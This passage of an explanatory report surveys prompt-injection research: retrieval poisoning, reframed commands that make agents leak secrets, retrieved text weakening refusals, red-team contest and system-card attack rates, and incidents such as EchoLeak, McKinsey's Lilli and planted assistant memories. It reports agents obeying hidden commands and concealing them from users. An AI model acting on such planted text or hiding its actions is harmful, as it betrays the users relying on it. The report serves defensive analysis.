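| Give a fixed answer | 4% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 77% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
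| Copy the planted command into outgoing email | 1% | 18% | 83% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 100% | 98% | 44% | 84% |
| Run code that steals login keys, one agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| Run code that steals login keys, team of agents | 58% | 80% | 54% | 36% |

The shortcut overstated the risk that GPT-4o-mini would spread the planted command and understated the risk that it would run malicious code. The two factors in the formula depend on each other, because the words that attract the search also change what the model reads. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to act on an email that closely matches the question, which would explain how adding a retrieval step could raise the success rate. Researchers therefore cannot reliably measure the two factors in separate experiments and multiply the results. Some of the smaller differences may also be chance,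 since each figure comes from ten questions run five times.

The last two rows show the largest change for GPT-4o. Working alone, it almost never ran the malicious code. In a team, where one agent read the emails and another ran code, the attack stole the keys in 80% of runs. The researchers think this happened because the agent running the code saw only a teammate's request, not the planted email or the user's question.

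The study tested only vector search, without keyword matching or a reranker, so its retrieval rates may not hold for current commercial products. A string of oddly chosen words might score poorly in keyword matching, and a reranker might demote a document that does not answer the question. It is uncertain how much these steps would help. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), a study of poisoning, found, as its title indicates, that a reranker gives only partial protection. At least one commercial system, a Microsoft product, has retrieved a planted command, which was delivered in a single email in the EchoLeak attack.

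A command is also easier to retrieve if it sits inside a page about something people search for. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built 6,200 pages resembling social media posts and planted commands in them, many in parts of the page that human readers don't see. They ran the whole process with both keyword and vector search on four open-weight models from three families. Their prompt told the models not to follow instructions in retrieved text. Without further defences, the planted commands took effect in 24.9% of queries on average. On 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation and forums, the rate was 22.7%. The pages probably avoided the retrieval barrier that Chang and colleagues found for bare commands because they already had a topic that could match a question.

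### Getting a planted command obeyed

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, isolated the second factor. They gave an agent a web page to summarise and a made-up secret that its policy allowed it to send to only one trusted address. The page contained a command that would leak the secret if the agent followed it. Because the researchers supplied the page directly, Pr(retrieved) was 1. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the poisoned page and did not leak it after reading a clean version.

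The researchers first tried ten kinds of overt attack, such as direct orders, hidden text and false claims of urgency. They then kept the same goal but reframed the request, so that the leak looked like a routine technical step or the destination looked like the trusted address.

| Model | Leaks with overt requests | Leaks with reframed requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
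| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Only GPT-4o resisted every overt request, but two reframings made it leak the secret in all 20 trials. Which reframings worked also varied by model, and one of those two never worked on GPT-4o-mini. The averages in the last column include one request that the researchers left unreframed for comparison, so they slightly understate the effect of reframing on GPT-4o.

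Small changes in wording had large effects. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one of the strongest reframings, and their success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. But when the researchers wrote 13 new framings from scratch, GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 130 trials. One published example could therefore help many attackers, because reusing a known attack was much easier than finding a new one.

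Reframing might work by getting GPT-4o to override its policy of protecting the secret, or by keeping it from applying the policy to the request, so that it treats the planted text as part of its task. Rahman and Kim tested this by deleting the policy. The overt attacks still succeeded 0% of the time, which suggests that the policy was not what had stopped them. The success rate of the reframed attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, less than the difference between two identical runs of the same test.

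This result favours the second explanation, that the model confuses instructions with data. GPT-4o seems to have ignored the overt requests because they looked out of place on a web page, and followed the reframed ones because they looked like part of the job. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking largely by style. But the ablation shows only that this policy did little. When the researchers wrote a much broader policy that banned sending the secret in any form, none of 120 trials leaked it. When they listed specific banned actions without that general phrase, the leak rate returned to 48.8%. So GPT-4o could apply a policy to these requests, but whether it did depended on the policy's exact wording.

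The agent in this study took a single step, and all six models are old by the standards of late 2026. The results also did not carry over to the ChatGPT website. When Rahman and Kim tried some of the same pages there, ChatGPT leaked the secret in none of 48 valid trials. They could not tell whether this was due to a different model, a filter or OpenAI's own system prompt.

### Whether added documents weaken refusals

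Retrieved text might also weaken a model's safeguards even when it contains no command and nobody planted it. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers clearly more often with the paragraphs. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

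Dangerous documents explain only part of this. The researchers classified 94.7% of the retrieved document sets as safe, but Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when using only those sets. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a sample of the failures, models sometimes put harmless facts to harmful use. For example, one turned a passage about police tracking devices into advice on escaping pursuit. In other cases, models added dangerous information from their training, despite instructions in the prompt to use only the documents.

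The experiment could not separate the effect of the documents' subject from the effect of having more text to read. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, designed a more controlled test. They put the same 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and harmless documents on unrelated subjects. This table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer:

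| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some correct answers weren't harmful because they described historical events or came with heavy caveats, so the researchers also had three automatic classifiers judge whether each answer was unsafe. The pattern was similar. Every model was least safe when a document contained the answer. Documents on the same topic clearly raised the rate of unsafe answers only for Qwen, though they raised it slightly for Phi-4. Unrelated documents produced the safest answers.

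When given unrelated documents, many models replied that the documents did not contain the information, without objecting to the question, so the low figures do not mean that the models became more careful. The condition is also a weak test of whether length alone does harm. In the published sample entry, the unrelated documents came to about 8,000 characters and the same-topic ones to about 34,000.

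The two studies had different results for harmless documents on a relevant topic, which raised the risk for most models in the first study but for only one or two in the second. The studies tested different models, which may fully explain the difference. The second study also checked that its same-topic documents did not answer the question, while the first used classifiers to judge whether documents were safe, so some of its "safe" documents may have contained useful parts of an answer. Harmless text therefore seems to raise the risk for some models, but not for models in general. Documents that contained the answer raised the risk substantially in all five models, and these documents were ordinary Wikipedia articles.

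Agents that run their own searches show a related problem. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusals fell on four benchmarks once models could retrieve information, in some cases to the level of models without safety training. Adding safety instructions to the prompt only partly restored refusals. The instruction to search and summarise may be as much a cause as the retrieved documents, because it directs the model towards finishing a task. *Tool Specifications Matter* (July 2026) reported that it was still unclear which parts of an agent's context weaken its refusals.

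A model that passed its safety tests without documents may behave differently once an operator connects it to an archive. An attacker could exploit this by planting a document that contains dangerous information, but someone would still have to ask the harmful question.

### Extracting a document store by asking

A user can also steal documents from a retrieval system without changing the stored documents or the system prompt. The user asks questions that make the search fetch private passages, and adds a request that makes the model repeat them. This differs from the other attacks, in which an outsider plants text and an innocent user triggers it.

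Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of theft in *ALDEN*. Their program uses each answer to estimate which subjects the store covers, then aims the next question at subjects the program has not yet reached. They gave each method 250 questions and let the system retrieve three passages at a time. On a collection of medical conversations, with a small Llama 2 model, the program extracted 574 different passages, compared with 445 for the best earlier method. Two older methods extracted 103 and 277, largely because they kept retrieving the same passages. On the Enron emails, 86.4% of the program's questions produced some personal information, such as a phone number or email address.

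Retrieving more passages per question increased the leak, so a larger *k* gives more material to attackers as well as to honest users. Searching the archive for planted text would not help against this attack, because the attack does not plant any. The freight company would instead have to check permissions before retrieval, so that an employee who cannot open the payroll file cannot get passages from it through the assistant.

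## Red-team contests and developers' own tests

In most of these experiments, researchers prepared an attack in advance and ran it unchanged. A real attacker who fails can reword the text in response to the particular model or defence and try again, which is called an adaptive attack. To test how well models withstand such attacks, developers and government institutes use red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses.

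### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a user's task, when the agent was about to read text from an outside source, and the participant wrote part of that text. In one, a user had asked for a summary of urgent email. The participant wrote the text of a marketing message and had to make the agent mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of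 the summary. Participants chose which model to attack, but saw the models only under anonymous labels.

Most attacks had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed the attack. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply, even when a log records every tool call.

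This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, so its published rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, only about 24% of harmful actions passed the check, and its published rate was 0.5%. An attacker who did not care whether the user found out would therefore have succeeded about twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about four times as often against Opus 4.5.

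Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were a trial round) and Opus 4.5 in 13. Agents with tools failed in 4.8% of attempts, agents that operated a screen in 3.1% and coding agents in 2.5%. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, which Andy Zou described in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, participants broke every agent and caused about one violation per 25 chats.

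To test whether attacks that work on one model also work on others, the researchers ran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken the most resistant models transferred best. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers therefore have good reason to develop attacks against the most resistant model available and then use them on others. But success was partly due to chance, since many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally broken.

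Some attacks also worked across very different tasks. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the task as a simulation, and together they succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a common weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions.

More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attacks. Across 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. Chance could easily produce a correlation of that size in such a small sample (*p* = 0.3), although there could also be a real link that the sample was too small to confirm. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. A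 developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Some conditions favoured the attacker. Unlike a stranger emailing the freight company, participants could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Other conditions made success less likely. Participants had to conceal the attack and could write in only one place, and many were beginners. A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so a team of such people might well exceed the stated upper bound.

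### Later rounds and system cards

Gray Swan has kept running the Arena. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios from submissions in the first half of the year, choosing attacks that worked on many models. Some developers publish their results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models.

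Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's filters against biological and cyber misuse switched on, but without its probes, which look for injected instructions in tool results. In 23% of runs on Fable 5.1, a filter passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have had extra safeguards, so the gap between companies doesn't reflect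 the models alone. Anthropic released an upgrade to Fable 5.1 in November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

A model's score can change when the benchmark changes. In July, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). By September its rate was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reported on, and began testing with the filters that hand requests to other models. The new attacks probably explain most of the rise, because attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally often whether or not a filter had passed the request to another model.

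**OpenAI** published its own figures for GPT-5.6 in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an automated attacker called GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat with Sol, the most capable version. Attacks hidden in content that an agent read succeeded much more often, averaging 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

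Gray Swan's July benchmark ranked those three versions in the opposite order. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%. The differences in OpenAI's test are small, and the two tests used different attacks and different ways of counting success. Still, a customer relying on OpenAI's figures would wrongly conclude that Luna resists Gray Swan's attacks better than Sol does.

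**Google** had published less. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that Google reported only improvements over earlier models for Gemini 3, with no absolute success rates. Outside tests suggest progress. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Reflection AI tested Beam, its first open-weight model, in two sets of simulated agent tasks. Each attack planted the same message, which impersonated the user. Without a defence prompt, the attack succeeded in 3.1% of 949 runs on the first set and 3.6% of 560 on the second. With a short prompt telling the model to ignore commands in tool results, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0%. Zero successes in 560 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, and the result covers only that message. The attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on either set, even without the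 defence prompt, so the test probably cannot distinguish between the most resistant models.

Reflection also commissioned a harder test from Gray Swan, with 85 scenarios and up to 200 attempts at each. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

### When the attacker improves

Gray Swan's test of Beam used Shade, an automated attacker that it trains by rewarding success. Anthropic uses Shade too. For its September card, Gray Swan trained one version on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. It also trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. These are the results with step-by-step reasoning on and the injection probes off:

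| Model | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 failed in fewer than 3% of attempts by the older attacker and more than 90% of attempts by the stronger one, although the model and the scenarios were the same. It resisted the older attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but was worse at resisting the stronger one. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet built a good enough attacker.

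Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive to the attacker, because Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. An outsider could not practise on the freight company's assistant, with its particular rules and files. But anyone can buy access to the underlying model and practise on an imitation of the assistant, so the test somewhat resembles a real attack.

The probes lowered the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. This would be a large improvement for a company trying to reduce the number of malicious emails that get through, but would barely help one that could not tolerate a single theft.

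Fable 5.1's results also suggest that its cyber filter, a safeguard against a different danger, made the system easier to hijack. All the stronger attacker's successes came after the filter had passed a request to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the requests passed to Opus 4.8 were not a random sample and may have contained the most potent attacks.

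Results for agents that browse the web were much better. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. For the September card, Anthropic used 110 scenarios and attacks first developed against Opus 4.7, with ten attempts at each scenario. With safeguards off, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in ten. No attacks succeeded against either model when Anthropic added the probes and a second filter on the agent's actions. This setup is closer to what customers use, but the attackers had not revised their attacks to get past those safeguards.

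### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

A success rate means little without its denominator. The contest's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attempts that participants submitted for judging, since people could see the agent's response first and mostly submitted the promising ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, Dziemian and colleagues measured success in the contest, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of very strong attacks. Together they produce six different rates for one model:

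| What counts as a success for the attacker | Rate |
|---|---|
| One contest attempt | 0.5% |
| One rerun of a selected contest attack | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 very strong attacks | 33.6% |
| At least one success in a contest scenario, over the whole contest | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 very strong attacks | 63.0% |

The first rate is so low partly because it includes beginners' failed attempts. The second and third come from attacks already chosen for their strength. The others measure whether an attacker succeeds at least once.

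The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, seems to offer a way to convert one kind of rate into another. With the contest rate of *p* = 0.5% and *k* = 100 attempts,

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>100</sup> = 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39%.

So if attempts were independent, a stranger who sent the freight company a hundred malicious emails would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, even against the most resistant model in the contest.

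As with Opus 4.6, the formula overstates the risk for Opus 4.5 on the benchmark of very strong attacks. At a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, it gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The main reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others, so a failure suggests that the next attempt will fail too. In the contest, nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. As a simplification, suppose that those 24 were impossible, that the other 13 were equally hard, and that participants spread their attempts evenly. To get an overall rate of 0.5%, each attempt at the 13 would have to succeed 0.5% × 37/13 ≈ 1.4% of the time. The chance of breaking a randomly chosen scenario within 100 attempts would then be

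(13/37) × (1 − (1 − 0.014)<sup>100</sup>) ≈ 27%,

and no number of attempts could raise it above 35%. Whenever difficulty varies between scenarios but stays fixed over time, the formula overestimates the average chance of success. This is little comfort to a company whose own system happens to be one of the easy ones.

The formula can instead underestimate the danger if attackers learn from each failure, because they are then more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Repeated attempts also risk exposing the attacker, since a hundred strange emails from one sender might lead the IT department to investigate.

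### Who chooses the attacks and who sees the results

Developers can test things that outsiders cannot, such as unreleased models and safeguards that exist only inside a product. They also choose the attacks, the settings and which results to publish. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the 90.9% figure. VentureBeat found in early 2026 that OpenAI's cards did not break results down by product type or number of attempts. Persistence can make attacks much more successful. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo in which attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over longer conversations. These attacks differ from prompt injection, but OpenAI's own card had no comparable figure.

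Outside researchers can read a system card critically without being able to check its numbers. A centre at the research institute Simula compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability but did not test the models (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Mistakes in the cards can go unnoticed for a while. Gray Swan found that some results in Anthropic's earlier cards were labelled "without thinking" although the models had been reasoning step by step, and Anthropic corrected this in September.

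The Arena is more independent than a developer's own test, but not fully independent. Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and employees of both companies and OpenAI are among the paper's authors. Gray Swan also tests models for developers. But the anonymous labels made it hard for participants to favour any developer. Two government bodies also took part and received all the data: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes such contests as a unique way to assess how well systems withstand attack.

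Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but the public can download only 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model. Withholding the rest is reasonable, because the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked on many other models. But it means that independent researchers cannot examine most of the successful attacks. It also makes it hard for them to tell whether a later model has become more resistant in general or has learned to recognise attacks its developer already had. The second possibility is serious, because Ye and colleagues found signs that models rely on familiarity. New rounds with new scenarios are the best way to check for it.

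Tests that developers don't control also have limits. In June 2026, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to break into an AI assistant failed. Willison took this as a sign that developers' training works, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The jump in Shade's success against Opus 5 supports that caution.

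Most of these tests also leave out part of what a customer would use, such as the vendor's filters or the permissions around an agent. Gray Swan has since organised a three-week contest against production agents, sponsored by Reflection AI and other developers. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

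## Demonstrations on deployed products

A deployed product combines a model with databases, mail systems and permissions. Security researchers who attack a live product have to deal with all of these, and sometimes they find a way in that doesn't involve the model at all.

### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built an assistant called Lilli for its staff of more than 43,000, who use it to analyse documents and search the firm's past research. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, got into the database behind Lilli. CodeWall described the intrusion nine days later in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

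The agent began with only a domain name. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests), 22 of which did not require a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database. Its programmers had protected the search terms but not the names of the data fields, which went straight into the database command. This allowed SQL injection, the old weakness that Willison compared to prompt injection in 2022. Over 15 tries, the agent learned more of the database's structure from error messages, until it retrieved live data. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the break-in took two hours and $20 worth of model use.

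The agent also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model, which showed how McKinsey had instructed the AI and what limits it had set. According to CodeWall, Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, without changing the software. CodeWall did not change the prompts, so the consequences it lists are hypothetical: subtly wrong financial models, confidential details in answers that consultants might paste into documents for clients, and deleted safeguards.

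The claim about rewriting has the least evidence. CodeWall describes "full read and write access" but published no record of a test write. The flaw was in a command that saves searches. Whether an attacker could use it to alter a different table depends on how McKinsey had set up the database and what permissions that command's account had. CodeWall also lists the 95 configurations among what its agent found beyond the database, so it is unclear how many of them the agent could have changed.

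In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but points out that CodeWall's post contains no screenshots or other proof. He also argues that CodeWall blurs what its agent could reach with what it retrieved. The figure of 57,000 user accounts is well above the number of McKinsey's staff and may just be a count of rows in a table.

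McKinsey responded on 11 March with McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), which is four sentences long. SmarterX, summarising a *Financial Times* report, adds a claim from a source close to the firm about the files. The two sides compare as follows:

| Subject | CodeWall's account | McKinsey's side |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Anyone could reach the database without logging in | The firm confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it within hours |
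| Chats | 46.5 million messages, stored as plain text | An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data |
| Files | 728,000 files, with direct download links | The source said the agent reached only the file names, because the files were stored separately |
| System prompts | Open to rewriting, left unchanged | The statement does not mention them |

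Both accounts can be true. CodeWall counted what its agent could have read, while McKinsey reported whether investigators had found signs of data being read. McKinsey's denial also covers only client data, whereas the first live record CodeWall describes was an employee's identifier. McKinsey neither confirmed nor denied anything about the prompts.

Both companies had commercial reasons to shape their accounts of the hack. CodeWall's post ends by inviting prospective customers to get in touch, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* treats the hack as advertising for CodeWall. McKinsey had to reassure its clients. It is also doubtful whether CodeWall had permission. Its agent had suggested McKinsey as a target because the firm publishes a policy for outsiders who report flaws, but Kiledjian notes that such a policy is not blanket authorisation to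 explore a production database. *Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database classes the case as an incident because of the reported access to a live system, even though nobody altered a prompt.

CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, since a company may log changes to its database or keep old versions of its prompts. A company that does neither would have to notice the change from the assistant's answers. That would be hard if the altered prompt, like those Pham and Le built, made the assistant misbehave only on chosen subjects.

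The laboratory experiments on rewritten prompts did not show how hard it is to reach a real company's prompt. Reaching Lilli's apparently took an afternoon and cost about as much as a lunch, and the type of flaw had been known since the 1990s.

### EchoLeak

An attacker who can only send email has to rely on the assistant to do the rest. Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, showed in January 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot would do it. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, retell the attack from Aim's report. It had four stages:

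1. The email arrives. It carries no malware and reads like an ordinary business message to a person, so Microsoft's detector for injected instructions lets it through.
2. Copilot retrieves it. The employee later asks a question about work, and the search puts the stranger's email into the context beside internal documents.
3. The model obeys. It picks out sensitive details from the context and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. It does not mention the email.
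4. The data gets out. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the details in it, towards the attacker. Microsoft had a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites for images. The filter missed the format of this link, and a Microsoft service on the approved list passed the request on.

Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack only works if the employee asks a question that brings the email into the context.

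Aim built a working attack that demonstrated the path from the email to the attacker's server. How much an attacker could have stolen is inferred from Copilot's access. Copilot could read what the employee could read, so an attack on a finance director would have put far more data at risk than one on a new recruit.

Microsoft took about four months to fix the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that it finished the patch in May 2025, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, and there was no evidence of malicious use. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began to strip some kinds of links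 and images from incoming messages, and it reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. The second change acts at an earlier step in the attack, but it also hides messages from Copilot that staff might need.

The only known data leak through EchoLeak happened in Aim's own tests. Willison (2025) described the attack as an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. In the earlier version he describes, the data leaves when the user clicks a link, and the new part of EchoLeak was removing that click. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known instance of somebody weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a production system.

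### The disclosures of July 2026

A little over a year later, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four pieces of research from about ten days in July. They concerned a forged click in a browser agent, a false memory planted by one email, a cheap backdoor in a model's parameters, and a count of changes to connectors, the links between an assistant and outside services. The security company Adversa AI wrote in *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) that four teams had "shipped working exploits against production agents" that month. If it meant the same four, that is an exaggeration, because the backdoor is in the model itself, not in its hidden text, and the count involves no attack.

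PromptArmor's *Claude and GPT connectors change every 9 minutes* lists 21 connectors that could previously only read data and then gained tools to create, edit or delete it. Another 50 changed the addresses they communicate with. These were the suppliers' own updates, and most were presumably harmless. But if the freight company's IT department approved a connector in June, the assistant may have been working from a different description by August. A malicious supplier could also change a connector after it was approved.

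Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude act in a browser where the user is already signed in to email and other accounts. In the spring, the security company LayerX found that any other extension could give Claude instructions, a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* describes a test in which a fake extension made Claude share a private Google Drive file with an outside address. In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

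Manifold Security then found that Claude for Chrome did not check whether the click that starts one of these tasks came from a person. Another extension with access to Claude's website could forge the click with six lines of code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. The attacker can only trigger instructions that Anthropic wrote. By default, the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything, but turning on "Act without asking" removes this step.

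Manifold demonstrated the forged click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) also lists sending email in the user's name as a possible consequence, but Manifold did not demonstrate this. Manifold also found a setting that could switch off the approval step, but only the extension itself could reach it, so an attacker would need another flaw to use it.

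Anthropic's response was less clear than Microsoft's. Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It closed the first because the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found both weaknesses still in the code. Anthropic had not released a patch as of 14 July.

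### Memories planted and memories stolen

The false memory in Constantin's list comes from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They attacked OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run for themselves. It keeps its memory in files and can check the user's email on a schedule. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack counted as successful only if the assistant saved a false note, gave no sign of it in its reply, and acted on it in a later session.

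Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write such emails by rewarding it when an email worked on a local imitation of the assistant. They then tested the model on 56 new cases, using a real mail server and inboxes that mixed harmless messages with the malicious one. Its emails succeeded in 49 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 40 on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. Because an assistant that works through an inbox reads every new message, this attack avoids the retrieval problem that Chang and colleagues measured.

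These rates are high, but they come from the researchers' own installations with invented users. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that users don't look at the memory files or the assistant's tool calls. Most probably don't, though a careful user could open the files and find the note.

Hand-written attacks on the same assistant were much less successful. The earlier attack used a trained attacker, which probably explains most of the difference. In IronCore Labs' *Prompt laundering*, a researcher emailed various hidden commands to OpenClaw running on the same generation of OpenAI model. The assistant recognised many of them, describing one as "a cute little prompt-injection test wrapped in a poem", and left the decision to the user when it was unsure. But the researcher also noticed that it copied parts of the attacks into its daily memory files, sometimes word for word, so an assistant can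 refuse a command and still keep its text for later.

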